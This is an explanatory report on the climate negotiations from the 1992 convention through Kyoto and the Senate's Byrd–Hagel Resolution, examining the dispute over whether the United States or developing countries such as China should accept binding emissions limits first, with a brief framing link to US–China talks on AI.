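# Who accepts binding limits first: climate negotiations from Kyoto to Paris, and AI talks

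## What was the dispute over who should be bound first?

Since 1992, governments have negotiated under a United Nations treaty over how far to cut the greenhouse gases that warm the planet, chiefly carbon dioxide (CO2) from coal, oil and gas. For most of the next two decades, a dispute over who should accept binding limits first stalled the talks. The United States refused binding limits on its emissions unless China and other developing countries accepted limits too, and those countries refused until rich countries had cut their emissions. The dispute matters again because the United States and China also lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and anyone who proposes limits on AI is soon told that one country cannot stop unless the other does.

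Climate is hard to bargain over because a country that cuts its emissions can't keep the benefit to itself. CO2 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a power station in Ohio warms Bangladesh just as much as a tonne from one in Shanxi. A country that burns less coal pays for the replacement itself, while every country benefits from the slightly lower temperatures, including those that did nothing. Economists call it free riding when a country benefits from others' cuts without sharing the cost. The temptation to free ride is very strong for a small country, since its own cuts barely change its climate. A large country gets more of the benefit of its own cuts, but still only part of it.

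A binding limit is a cap or a cut that a state must meet by law, under a treaty it has joined. A state can miss a goal, by contrast, without breaking the law. Binding limits are somewhat weaker than the term suggests, because no police force enforces treaties and members can usually leave after giving notice. Governments still want them because, with the other side's signature on a binding limit, they can at least tell their own voters and industries that the other side is bound too.

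### The 1992 convention and its lists

The treaty is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), or climate convention for short. It was adopted in New York on 9 May 1992 and entered into force on 21 March 1994 (United Nations, 1992). Governments began signing it at the Rio de Janeiro summit in June 1992. Nearly every state joined, including the United States.

The convention ends with two lists of countries. Annex I covers the industrialised countries and the former Soviet bloc, about three dozen in all. Annex II covers only the richer Annex I countries, those that in 1992 belonged to the OECD, a group of wealthy economies. All other countries, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea, are on neither list. The convention's term for them is "developing country parties".

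The lists matter because they carry different duties. All members have to report their emissions and run some kind of climate programme. Annex I countries also have to adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning them to 1990 levels. When it approved the convention, the European Community described this as a commitment to "take measures to limit anthropogenic emissions", which is a duty to try. Annex II countries must also help pay for what developing countries do. Under Article 4, how far developing countries carry out their own duties depends on whether they receive that money and technology, so the treaty already set an order in which countries would act.

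The 1990 aim was not binding, so the US and Japan broke no law when their emissions of CO2 from fossil fuels rose between 1990 and 2000. US emissions rose by 19% and Japan's by 7%, according to the *2025 report* (2025) from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database.

The other members also cannot add a country to Annex I without its consent. South Korea has stayed off the list. In 2024 it emitted 588 million tonnes of fossil CO2, slightly more than Germany.

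The principle behind the lists is in Article 3 of UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, under which members are to protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every member has a duty, but its size depends on the member's past emissions and means. Under the same article, developed countries therefore "should take the lead in combating climate change".

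Both camps signed that principle, and both could accept it because it left so much out. It set no figure for how far ahead the leaders must get, and no date or income at which the followers must start. It also combined two different reasons for leading, having caused the problem and being able to afford the remedy. At Rio the United States stated for the record, about a parallel clause in the summit's declaration, that it accepted a special role for developed countries because of their wealth and expertise, but not any liability or any lessening of developing countries' responsibilities. Developing countries read the same principle as developed countries' admission of past responsibility.

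### What each side had on its side

The figures below cover the two countries at the centre of the dispute. Annual emissions come from EDGAR, for the years nearest the main events. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries only, comes just before the second row, and the 2009 Copenhagen conference falls between the third and fourth. The figures per person are annual emissions divided by population. The cumulative totals start from The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026), which is assumed to run to 2024. The earlier totals are estimates to the nearest ten billion tonnes, made by subtracting EDGAR's emissions and assuming they changed in a straight line between the listed years.

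| Year | US, annual (billion tonnes) | China, annual (billion tonnes) | US, per person (tonnes) | China, per person (tonnes) | US, total since 1850 (billion tonnes) | China, total since 1850 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 20 | 2 | 250 | 40 |
| 2000 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 21 | 3 | 310 | 70 |
| 2005 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 20 | 5 | 340 | 90 |
| 2015 | 5.1 | 10.7 | 16 | 8 | 390 | 180 |
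| 2024 | 4.6 | 13.1 | 14 | 9 | 435 | 285 |

China, India and their allies based their argument on the right-hand side of that table. Past emissions matter because only a limited amount of CO2 can be emitted before warming reaches a given level. Carbon Brief's *China’s emissions have now caused more global warming than EU* puts the allowance for 1.5C of warming at about 2,800 billion tonnes, counting from before the industrial age. Counting emissions from both fuel and forest clearing, the United States has used 542 billion tonnes of it and China 336 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *World’s biggest historic polluter*, an analysis of the US decision to leave the convention. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, has therefore used 19% of the shared allowance. It emitted much of that before China had a lot of industry. As late as 1950, Europe and the United States produced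 over 85% of annual emissions, according to Our World in Data's *CO₂ emissions*.

Emissions per person also differed widely. In 1990 people in developed countries emitted 10.6 tonnes each, compared with 1.4 in developing countries as a whole and 0.7 in India, according to the *Trade and Development Report, 2009* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. A cap near then-current levels would have legally limited Indians to less than a tonne each a year while allowing Americans about twenty. If past emissions are also counted, the United States is ten times as accountable per person as China for the rise in CO2, and 25 times as accountable as India, according to a calculation by Hansen and Sato cited in *Young People's Burden* (2016).

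This side could quote the convention. In its preamble, governments noted that the largest share of past and current emissions came from developed countries. They also accepted that developing countries' share would grow "to meet their social and development needs", according to Global Issues' *UN Framework Convention on Climate Change*. On this reading, the deal allowed for growth in China's emissions, and demanding a cap was an attempt to renegotiate it.

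Each country's share of the blame depends heavily on the starting year, though. Hardly anyone in 1900 knew that burning coal would warm the planet, and blame should arguably begin when governments understood what they were doing. Doyle (2015), in *China To Surpass U.S. as Top Cause of Modern Global Warming*, reported for Reuters that China's cumulative emissions since 1990 would pass those of the United States in 2015 or 2016. The per-person argument has also become much weaker for China, which now emits 9 tonnes a head, well over the European Union's 5 or 6. It has held up much better for India, which still emits about 2.

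The American argument was about future emissions: a treaty could not stop the total from rising if it left out the countries where emissions were growing. Later data from EDGAR support this. World fossil emissions rose from 22.7 billion tonnes in 1990 to 39.6 billion in 2024. China accounts for 63% of the increase and India for another 15%, while US emissions fell by 7% and those of the present EU members by 35%. Even if the United States had emitted nothing in 2024, the world would still have emitted 35 billion tonnes, about 50% more than in 1990.

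Limiting only one side could even make matters worse. If a cap raises the price of energy in Pennsylvania, some steelmaking may move to a country without a cap, perhaps to dirtier plants. An American worker would lose a job, and the atmosphere would gain little. Economists call it carbon leakage when limits in some countries raise emissions in countries without them. On this view, the preamble's line about a growing share summed up the problem.

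China's emissions rose throughout the dispute, and after 2000 they rose extremely fast. They may now be falling. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, projects that fossil emissions in 2026 will fall by 0.9% in China but rise by 1.3% in the US and 4.4% in India.

The two claims are compatible. The developing countries were talking about who ought to bear the cost, and the Americans about whether a partial deal would work. A person could accept both and conclude that rich countries should pay for cuts in poor ones, which is roughly what the Annex II duty was for. Neither claim establishes whether either side would have accepted a limit if the other had gone first.

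### Two countries and one cut each

Economists often simplify the problem to a game between two identical countries, each of which can either cut its emissions or not. Suppose a cut costs the country that makes it 4 and gives each country, including that one, a benefit of 3. If both cut, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only one cuts, it gets 3 − 4 = −1 and the other gets 3. If neither cuts, both get 0. In the table, the first number in each cell is country A's result and the second is country B's.

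| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A does not cut | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 3 by staying out. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by staying out. Staying out is better for A by 1 in either case, so A stays out, and so does B by the same reasoning. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 0 when both could have had 2 by cutting.

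Going first does not help here. If A cuts first, B still does best by doing nothing and getting the 3. A promise from B to follow does not help either, because B will want to break it when the time comes.

The game changes if a country faces a penalty of 2 for staying out while the other cuts, such as a tariff on its exports or the loss of a trading privilege. Staying out then yields 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from joining in. If the other country does nothing, cutting alone still yields −1, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each country's best move is to do whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 creates an assurance game, while a penalty below 1 leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place.

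An assurance game can still end badly because it has two stable outcomes, both countries cutting and neither cutting. If each waits for the other, both can stay at a payoff of 0 for years. If *p* is the chance that B cuts, cutting gives A an average payoff of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and staying out gives it *p*. Cutting is better for A when 3*p* − 1 is larger than *p*, so A will cut if it thinks the chance that B cuts is above one half.

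In this game, one side can safely go first if the other can see it do so and the payoffs are what they seem. If A cuts, B does best by cutting too, and A gets its payoff of 2. A has reason to fear going first only if it is unsure of B's payoffs, or if the wait for B's response would be long and damaging. That is much more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, where the side that goes first always loses.

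The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both a government will say that it won't act before the other does. In the assurance game the government is sincere, but in the prisoner's dilemma this is an excuse, since it would stay out even after the other had cut. Whether either game fits what the United States and China did is an open question at this point. The two countries were never identical, and a government may also have refused because it thought the cuts were too expensive whatever anyone else did, or because it thought someone else should pay for them.

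## Why did Kyoto limit rich countries and not China?

The Kyoto Protocol limited only Annex I countries because governments had agreed to that two years earlier, before they discussed any numbers. They agreed to it at the climate convention's first conference, held in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995.

### The Berlin Mandate

In Berlin, the members had to review whether the existing aim for Annex I countries, a return to 1990 emissions by 2000, was strong enough. It did not cover the years after 2000, and most of the countries were going to miss it. The exceptions were the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, according to the *Summary of the First Conference of the Parties for the Framework Convention* (1995) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks.

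In September 1994 the alliance of small island states, which feared rising seas, proposed a protocol (a further treaty under the convention) that would oblige Annex I countries to cut CO2 emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. Even this ambitious draft contained no new duties for developing countries.

The main pressure for an exemption came from the G77, a bloc of about 130 developing countries that negotiates together with China. The Philippines, speaking for the bloc in Berlin, said responsibility should not shift from Annex I countries to everyone else. India wanted a protocol with commitments for Annex I countries only. China rejected both new duties for developing countries and any attempt to sort them into new categories. African governments appealed to the right to development and the polluter-pays principle. Several delegations said rich countries should first keep the promises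 they had already made.

The G77 was badly split over whether to have a protocol at all. China thought most states were not ready to negotiate one, and the oil exporters, who stood to lose sales, wanted to wait for more science. India had held a similar view but changed its mind in Berlin. When the G77 deadlocked, India gathered 72 developing countries, without the oil exporters, and proposed its own draft, which became the basis for the talks. Many of the countries that wanted to be exempt were therefore also pushing hard for rich countries to accept real cuts.

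Some rich countries had hoped for a different deal. Germany had circulated a paper with different duties for different groups of developing countries. New Zealand wanted the developing countries that emitted most to help lead the reductions, and Australia wanted action by everyone. At 11 pm on the last night, ministers took over the negotiations. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister and president of the conference, put the developing countries in one room and the OECD countries in another, and went between them until they agreed at 6 am.

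*Global Climate Change* (Morrissey, 1996), a briefing for the US Congress, reprinted the decision. Governments declared the existing aim "not adequate" and agreed to negotiate numerical limits for Annex I countries, for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. The negotiations were to finish in 1997. Governments also agreed that the process would "not introduce any new commitments for Parties not included in Annex I", citing the same grounds as the convention's preamble.

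The United States accepted this, including the exemption it would later oppose, and even proposed the name "Berlin Mandate" as a compliment to the hosts. The exemption probably seemed a small concession in 1995, because the mandate contained no figures and the US did not accept that its own limit should be binding until the next conference, in Geneva in July 1996.

By then, Morrissey reported, members of Congress worried that exempting developing countries would put American firms at a disadvantage in world markets. Critics also objected that the treaty's members had not agreed on how to move developing countries into Annex I as they grew richer. Timothy Wirth, the State Department official in charge, supported what he called "graduation to compliance", but nobody had negotiated the terms.

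### "If you don't deliver, we won't deliver"

In October 1997, six weeks before the Kyoto conference, President Bill Clinton called for "meaningful participation" by developing countries. The Senate had set its own conditions in July. Clinton's phrase was vague, but the US delegation explained at Kyoto that developing countries, except the poorest, could accept targets that slowed the growth of their emissions without requiring cuts.

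American negotiators had proposed, under the name "evolution", that all members adopt binding provisions by about 2005 that would give every country a numerical obligation. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a history written for the convention's secretariat, describes how Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, deliberately kept the idea off the agenda. He judged that it fell outside the Berlin Mandate, but he thought the full conference could properly discuss it and passed it on to Kyoto.

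New Zealand brought it up there on 5 December. Its delegate said that voters in Annex I countries needed assurance that developing countries would accept binding limits later. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), the proposal worked as follows:

- Annex I countries would carry out their Kyoto commitments, which the draft assumed would run through 2014.
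- Developing countries, except the least developed, would take on binding limits after that.
- If Annex I countries failed to meet their Kyoto commitments, developing countries would not have to keep theirs.
- Governments would settle the new limits in talks ending by 2002.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Switzerland, Poland and Slovenia supported the plan. Canada pointed out that staggered duties had worked under other agreements. Hungary added that former communist countries had joined Annex I despite their economic difficulties, so others could too. The European Union agreed that developing countries would eventually have to limit emissions, but held that the Berlin Mandate ruled out new commitments for them now and that rich countries had to lead. It suggested reviewing everyone's commitments later.

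Most of the 46 speakers represented developing countries and strongly opposed the proposal. The G77's speaker cited their low emissions per person and their need to develop, and ended with "no". India objected to losing its fair share of room to grow. China raised Annex I countries' performance on their existing commitments. Brazil's delegate heard one rich country imply "if you don't deliver, we won't deliver", and replied "until you deliver, we don't discuss". The G77 then refused to join a smaller group to discuss the proposal, and the conference dropped it.

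On paper, New Zealand's proposal addressed the fear of going first. Rich countries would act first, and developing countries would be released from their own commitments if the rich countries failed to do so. If developing countries had wanted only an assurance that others would act, they should at least have been interested.

But the timetable would have required developing countries to settle their limits by 2002, years before anyone could check whether rich countries had met their Kyoto targets. They would have been relying on governments that were already missing the 1990 aim. Brazil's objection was therefore reasonable, and rich countries could have met it by fulfilling their own commitments before asking developing countries to accept limits. India's objection was harder to meet, because a cap that left too little room for growth would have been unfair to Indians even if every rich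 country had kept its word.

### The article that disappeared on the last night

The conference also considered a much milder proposal. A draft article on voluntary commitments would have let a developing country choose to take on a limit without requiring others to do so.

The convention already had a clause for developing countries that wanted to volunteer, but it was too rigid to be much use. Volunteers had to accept the Annex I aim unchanged, with its 1990 baseline and 2000 date, which was unrealistic for a country whose emissions had grown quickly since 1990. Depledge recounted that Estrada wrote a more flexible version that let volunteers propose a different level and timing. He built on an idea from the island states that the G77 and China had originally supported.

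Countries that volunteered for targets under the article might have made money, because the protocol was to include emissions trading. Suppose a country expects to emit 120 million tonnes a year and accepts a target of 115. If it gets down to 110, it can sell the spare 5 million tonnes to a country over its limit. The US described such targets as a "growth budget". Mexico wanted volunteers to have full access to trading and face no penalties or fines, which would have made volunteering more attractive.

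Many developing countries still opposed the article. In the final session, which began around 1 am on 11 December, India complained that the article would create a category of country that the convention did not recognize. China argued that the commitments were voluntary in name only, since each would fix a level of emissions and so impose an obligation that developing countries did not have. It added that volunteers would endanger their status as developing countries. Uganda's delegate said voluntary commitments would no longer be voluntary in years to come.

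Rich countries had given developing countries some grounds to fear that the voluntary article would be used to press them into commitments. In October the EU had suggested that the article could be used to bring in Mexico and South Korea, which had recently joined the OECD, and both objected to being singled out. Turkey was asking to be taken off the convention's lists of rich countries, and during the Kyoto conference the EU and Australia replied that it should first indicate that it was willing to take on obligations under the article. In the opening session, the G77's speaker had also complained of threats to aid if developing countries did not accept a process leading to later commitments. A poor country could reasonably expect donors to ask why it hadn't volunteered once a few of its neighbours had.

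Argentina and Britain tried to deal with this by proposing a ban on discrimination against countries that did not volunteer. The Philippines said it could support the article only if such concerns were addressed. Estrada replied that it was too late for amendments.

Some opponents also wanted to protect their oil sales. Of the eleven countries that Earth Negotiations Bulletin listed as calling for deletion, five (Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Venezuela, Iran and the United Arab Emirates) belonged to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Each additional country with a limit meant a smaller market for oil. These five did not want the limits at all, so they hardly cared which countries accepted them first.

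Developing countries were divided over the article. Depledge counted 14 speakers broadly against it and 13 broadly for it, and Samoa's delegate, one of the 13, spoke for 36 countries. South Korea also defended the article. The convention's members had never agreed on a voting rule, so they had to decide by consensus. Estrada declared that there was no consensus and deleted the article.

At about 8:15 am, Argentina's delegate asked to discuss voluntary commitments on another occasion. The US supported her, and China and Saudi Arabia objected. She replied that for Argentina "the matter was not closed".

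### What each side accepted

The conference adopted the protocol later that day. Annex I countries agreed to cut their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases to at least 5% below 1990 levels over the compliance period, 2008 to 2012. Each country also got its own target. The table compares some of the figures in Estrada's 9 December draft with the final ones. Most are changes from 1990 levels, and all come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

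| | Draft of 9 December | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −8% | −8% |
| United States | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | −4.5% | −6% |
| Russia | −5% | 0% |
| Australia | +5% | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% | +10% |

Delegates had discussed several formulas for setting these targets, based on social and economic criteria, but in the end each government offered what it thought it could manage and Estrada pushed for more. Some observers compared the process to an auction in a bargain basement. The US initially offered only to return to 1990 levels but agreed to a 7% cut. Russia was allowed to stay at 1990 levels, although Soviet industry had collapsed and its emissions were already far below that, so it would have many allowances to sell without doing anything. Samoa warned that such sales could let other countries evade their limits on a large scale.

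A target applied to the five years as a whole, so a country's allowance was its base-year emissions multiplied by its target percentage and then by five. For the United States, counting only the 5.0 billion tonnes of CO2 it emitted from fossil fuels in 1990, that gives 0.93 × 5.0 × 5, or about 23 billion tonnes. This is 4.65 billion a year, about a fifth less than the country emitted in 2000. It could have closed part of the gap by buying allowances abroad or planting forests, but the target was still demanding.

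Developing countries accepted no limits, but they did agree to some general duties along with everyone else. Under Article 10, all members are to draw up programmes for counting their emissions, reducing them and adapting to a warmer climate. These duties are loosely worded. Countries are to plan their emissions counts "where relevant and to the extent possible", and developing countries need only "seek to include" their climate programmes in their reports. Rich countries also promised to pay the full agreed cost of some of this work.

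Developing countries could also take part in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme for earning credits from projects that cut emissions. Brazil had proposed a fund paid for by fines on Annex I countries that exceeded their limits, but in talks with the United States the proposal became a market. Suppose a Japanese power company pays for a wind farm in India. An independent body estimates how much more CO2 India would have emitted without it, say 100,000 tonnes a year, and certifies credits for that amount. Japan can then count the credits towards its target and emit 100,000 tonnes more at home.

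The CDM does not in itself lower world emissions. If the estimate is right, the Indian cut cancels out the extra Japanese emissions, and the cut happens where it is cheaper. If someone would have built the wind farm anyway, world emissions go up. Delegates knew about this problem, so projects had to show reductions "additional" to any that would have happened without them. But nobody can observe what would have happened, and both the buyer and the seller of credits gain from a generous estimate.

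The CDM was also a better deal for most developing countries than the deleted article on voluntary targets would have been. A country with a voluntary target could sell only the amount by which its emissions fell below that target, and it risked missing the target if its economy grew faster than expected. Under the CDM, it could earn money from individual projects with no cap on its total emissions. Once the CDM was agreed, China and India had even less reason to accept a cap.

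### Was the exemption permanent?

The texts left the exemption open to change, although people often describe it as permanent. The Berlin Mandate ruled out new commitments for developing countries only in the talks it launched, which ended at Kyoto. The protocol's targets ran out in 2012. Its members were to review the protocol regularly and could amend it to add a country to the list of targets if that country agreed.

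The exemption for developing countries had no end date. Governments had set no income or level of emissions at which a country should take on a limit, and the G77 had just rejected New Zealand's attempt to start talks on one. The protocol provided for new targets for Annex I countries after 2012, but other countries would have no target, however rich they became, unless they chose to take one on. The exemption could fairly be called indefinite, which an American senator could reasonably find almost as bad as permanent.

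Two developing countries soon volunteered for limits. At the convention's meeting in Buenos Aires in November 1998, President Carlos Menem announced that Argentina would take on an emissions target for 2008 to 2012. Eizenstat (1998), the US under secretary of state, called the announcement historic. edie's *Climate talks agree deadline* reported that Kazakhstan said at the same meeting it was willing to accept binding limits like those of developed countries.

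Argentina and Kazakhstan both stood to gain from accepting limits. Pedace noted in *Argentinean Voluntary Commitment to Increase Emissions* that the two governments could expect a better chance of trading emissions quotas. Kazakhstan's emissions, like Russia's, had fallen steeply with the end of the Soviet Union, so a limit near its 1990 level would have given it plenty of quota to sell. India Environment Portal's *No Headway* accused American diplomats of looking for weak points in the G77 and using Argentina as a model to hold up to the other members.

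Argentina and Kazakhstan took different legal routes in their offers. By May 1999 Kazakhstan had decided to join Annex I, for which there was a procedure. Argentina wanted a target without joining, which the deleted article would have allowed. At the next conference, in Bonn in late 1999, Argentina presented a limit tied to the size of its economy, so that its emissions could rise as the economy grew. edie's *Questions raised as Argentina and Kazakhstan move closer to Kyoto* reported that Argentina wanted international recognition for this limit, although Kyoto's existing targets were not linked to economic output. Kazakhstan formally repeated its request in Bonn, and according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Argentina And Kazakhstan Join Frontlines In Battle Against Global Warming*, negotiators left the decision to a later meeting.

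Neither Argentina nor Kazakhstan had a binding Kyoto target when the compliance period began in 2008. Argentina never got one. Governments included a target for Kazakhstan in 2012, when they agreed on a second round for 2013 to 2020. Kazakhstan had first offered to accept one fourteen years earlier.

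## What did the Byrd–Hagel Resolution demand, and did it keep the United States out?

When the American delegation agreed to a 7% cut at Kyoto, it already knew that the Senate objected. On 25 July 1997, four months before the conference, senators voted 95–0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that limited only the rich countries. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution is usually given as the reason the United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, but the senators who voted for it disagreed about what it meant, and even about whether the planet was warming.

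### Two tests and no legal force

Under the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States "should not be a signatory" to a climate agreement that failed either of two tests:

- If the agreement set new commitments for Annex I countries, it also had to set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing country parties. These had to limit or reduce their emissions and apply in the same compliance period.
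- The agreement must not cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

Senators also wanted any treaty the president sent them to come with a detailed account of its costs and the laws needed to carry it out.

The first test was less strict than it sounds, because a commitment to "limit" emissions can be a cap well above their present level, which leaves a country room to grow. But the commitment had to be specific and have a schedule, so a promise to negotiate later would not have been enough. New Zealand's plan at Kyoto would have failed the test, even though the American delegation supported it, because developing countries' limits would have started only after the compliance period. The deleted article on voluntary commitments would probably have failed too, because it did not require any country to make a commitment.

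Senators did not specify how strict the developing countries' limits had to be, or whether all 129 of those countries had to accept limits or only the big emitters. They also did not define "serious harm" to the American economy, so a senator who thought the American cuts too expensive could still have rejected the treaty under that test even if China and India had accepted limits.

The resolution was a "sense of the Senate" resolution, a formal statement of opinion that did not bind the president, so Clinton was free to sign a treaty that failed both tests. But under the Constitution, the president cannot join a treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Cutting emissions would also have required ordinary legislation. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party*, point out that opponents can often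 hold up such bills in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to proceed.

### Ninety-five votes, several aims

The Senate debated the resolution for about two hours. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, controlled the hour not allotted to its supporters, but he also voted for it. So did all the other senators who spoke or submitted statements, 24 in total, according to the official transcript, the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). Five senators missed the vote, three of whom had cosponsored the resolution.

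Hagel spoke first. He called the need for a treaty "questionable" and the science "inconclusive and contradictory", and cited satellite data that showed slight cooling. He also worried that a UN agency might inspect American companies and shut them down, and that limits on fuel might hamper the armed forces.

Byrd, who spoke next, disagreed with his co-sponsor about the science. He was 79, and it seemed to him that droughts, floods and heat waves had become worse during his lifetime. He thought the evidence good enough to justify "our taking some action and taking it now". He said the Senate was "certainly not" insisting on identical limits for every country. Limits should depend on a country's level of development, he said, and the first commitments "could be relatively modest" and become stricter over time.

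Byrd insisted that developing countries be legally bound from the start. "I am not out to kill the treaty," he said, but if it exempted them until some future date, "count me in on the assassination of the treaty".

Kerry, who thought warming was real and serious, called the cosponsors a "strange hybrid" because some of them wanted no treaty at all. Several speeches confirmed this. James Inhofe of Oklahoma, a cosponsor, said he would oppose ratification whatever happened. Pat Roberts of Kansas told farmers that the UN wanted to control "what comes out of the cow", and said the resolution opposed any legally binding UN-sponsored greenhouse treaty. His written statement, however, objected only to a treaty that bound developed nations alone.

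Senators who wanted a treaty were worried about the wording, and some of them used the debate to get Byrd's interpretation on the record. Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico asked him whether the resolution required identical commitments from rich and developing countries. Byrd replied that this "would not be a correct interpretation". John Chafee of Rhode Island, a Republican, asked much the same question and got the same answer. But Byrd spoke only for himself, and other senators interpreted the same sentence differently, as the table shows.

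| Senator | What developing countries would have to accept | View of a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd (Democrat) | Binding limits suited to their level of industry, starting when the rich countries' limits did | In favour, on those terms |
| Kerry (Democrat) | Binding limits, with some extra years for countries short of money or technology | In favour |
| Lieberman (Democrat) | Numerical targets that could start after the rich countries' targets but within the same period | In favour |
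| Lott (Republican) | The same rules at the same time | Against the draft; thought the science unsettled |
| Kyl (Republican) | More than the resolution required | Against binding limits on the United States |

Jon Kyl of Arizona called the Senate's condition "not sufficient" because developing countries could meet its timetable with limits so lax that they changed nothing. He also presumed that many of the resolution's supporters would "under no circumstances" accept binding limits on the United States.

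Even Byrd and Kerry, who agreed for much of the debate, did not agree on everything. Near the end, Kerry said that nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate, the 1995 decision that had exempted developing countries. But the resolution's first test rejected that mandate. Byrd answered that Kerry's reading was "not my view at all", and Kerry asked for another minute to correct himself.

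### Would the factories move to China?

Byrd and Hagel both feared that limits on rich countries alone would drive American industry abroad. In testimony from June (Congressional Record, 1997), Byrd suggested that China might expect to gain from its exemption, since firms could relocate there rather than clean up at home. Unusually, unions and manufacturers both agreed with him, which helps explain why so many Democrats cosponsored the resolution. Barbara Mikulski of Maryland gave jobs as her only reason for supporting it.

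Senators cited widely varying estimates of job losses. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, put the loss at 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of 600,000 jobs a year. A newspaper article that Hagel added to the record gave a total of 250,000, citing a model by the consultancy Charles River Associates.

Frank Murkowski of Alaska relied on a study from the Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, which looked at particular industries. Among its findings were these:

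- 20 to 30% of the basic chemical industry could move to developing countries over 15 to 30 years, with the loss of 200,000 jobs.
- Steel production could fall by 30%, with the loss of 100,000 jobs.
- Every plant in the country that made new aluminium could close by 2010.

Hagel quoted a prediction in the study's draft report that the main effect would be to move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the treaty. Byrd was more careful, describing the alarming results as a worst case. These were all forecasts, made before any country had a binding limit.

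The Clinton administration could have offered a better estimate, but it had just stopped trying to produce one. Janet Yellen, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had told a House committee that month that the administration's economic study had failed. Senators therefore had to judge "serious harm" from studies whose estimates of the effect on jobs differed sixfold, and several of those studies came from groups that opposed the treaty. Max Baucus of Montana gave the acid rain program as a reason to distrust the higher figures. After Congress let power companies trade permits for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, the cuts cost less than a tenth of what industry had predicted.

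Senator after senator warned that China's emissions would pass those of the United States by 2015. If anything, the warning was too cautious, since EDGAR's figures for fossil CO2 show China already ahead by 2005.

Kyl came close to identifying a difficulty in Byrd's position. If the worry is that factories will move to China, a modest limit on China may do little to stop them. Suppose China accepts a cap of 6 billion tonnes a year and expects to emit 5 billion. A smelter that moves there from Kentucky and emits a million tonnes a year would fit under the cap, so nobody would have to pay for its emissions. The American workers would lose their jobs just as they would without a cap.

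Emissions trading could fix this. If China can sell its spare allowances at, say, $20 a tonne, the smelter's million tonnes cost it $20 million a year in lost sales. The Chinese government would then have a reason to charge the smelter for its emissions or turn it away. A generous cap with trading can therefore protect American jobs that the same cap alone would not, if the Chinese government passes on the cost.

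Byrd was open to emissions trading and thought it might encourage developing countries to accept binding commitments. Hagel said that he was "not in favor of any sort or form of emissions trading". He also opposed joint implementation, under which a company gets credit for paying for emissions cuts abroad. These were the main inducements the United States could offer poorer countries, so Hagel was demanding that China accept a limit while ruling out the most promising ways to persuade it.

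### Signed, shelved and rejected

Clinton announced his negotiating position on 22 October 1997, including a call for "meaningful participation" by developing countries. Hagel rejected it in the Senate the next day (Congressional Record, 1997). By his interpretation, all of the roughly 130 developing nations, including China, Mexico, India and Brazil, had to commit to specific limits in the same period as the United States. He then quoted Clinton's negotiator in Bonn, who had assured other governments that week that the American proposal "imposes no new substantive commitments on developing countries now".

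Larry Craig of Idaho went further in the same debate, saying that binding obligations "simply do not work", however far into the future governments pushed them. China's participation could hardly have resolved that objection.

Byrd reacted much more warmly to the Kyoto agreement than Hagel did to Clinton's plan. In a letter to Clinton on 16 December, which he later put in the Congressional Record (1998), he praised the American negotiators and called the result "a worthwhile work in progress". He also said that the protocol failed the first test, because the biggest emitters in the developing world had not accepted binding commitments. He hoped that China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and Argentina would join. His interpretation was therefore narrower than Hagel's in a second way, because it concerned the big emitters rather than 130 countries.

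In a speech on 29 January 1998, Byrd said the protocol had "virtually no chance" of getting the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. He could not tell whether it failed the economic test, because the administration had still not produced a full analysis. Meeting the target would mean cutting emissions more than 30% below where they would otherwise be in 2008 to 2012, which he thought implausible without a strong emissions trading system.

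Byrd asked Clinton not to sign the Kyoto Protocol yet. He feared that developing countries would take a signature to mean that the Americans had talked tough but would go along anyway, and would then hold out more stubbornly. Clinton's administration signed on 12 November 1998, the day after Argentina announced that it would take on a target. Signing went against the plain wording of the resolution, which covered signing as well as ratifying.

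The White House's *Statement By The Press Secretary* (1998) stressed that signing did not legally commit the United States to carry out the protocol. Clinton would not submit it to the Senate without "the meaningful participation of key developing countries". This condition was looser than the Senate's because it covered only "key" countries and "meaningful participation" could be read in many ways.

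*U.S. Signs Protocol on Greenhouse Gases* (Lobe, 1998) reports that Argentina and Kazakhstan had by then offered to accept limits, but that administration officials and their Republican opponents agreed those two were not enough. Officials also told reporters they were unlikely to submit the treaty before the 2000 elections because Republicans held the Senate. They seem to have been waiting for a more favorable Senate as well as for China to accept limits. Clinton left office in January 2001 without submitting the treaty.

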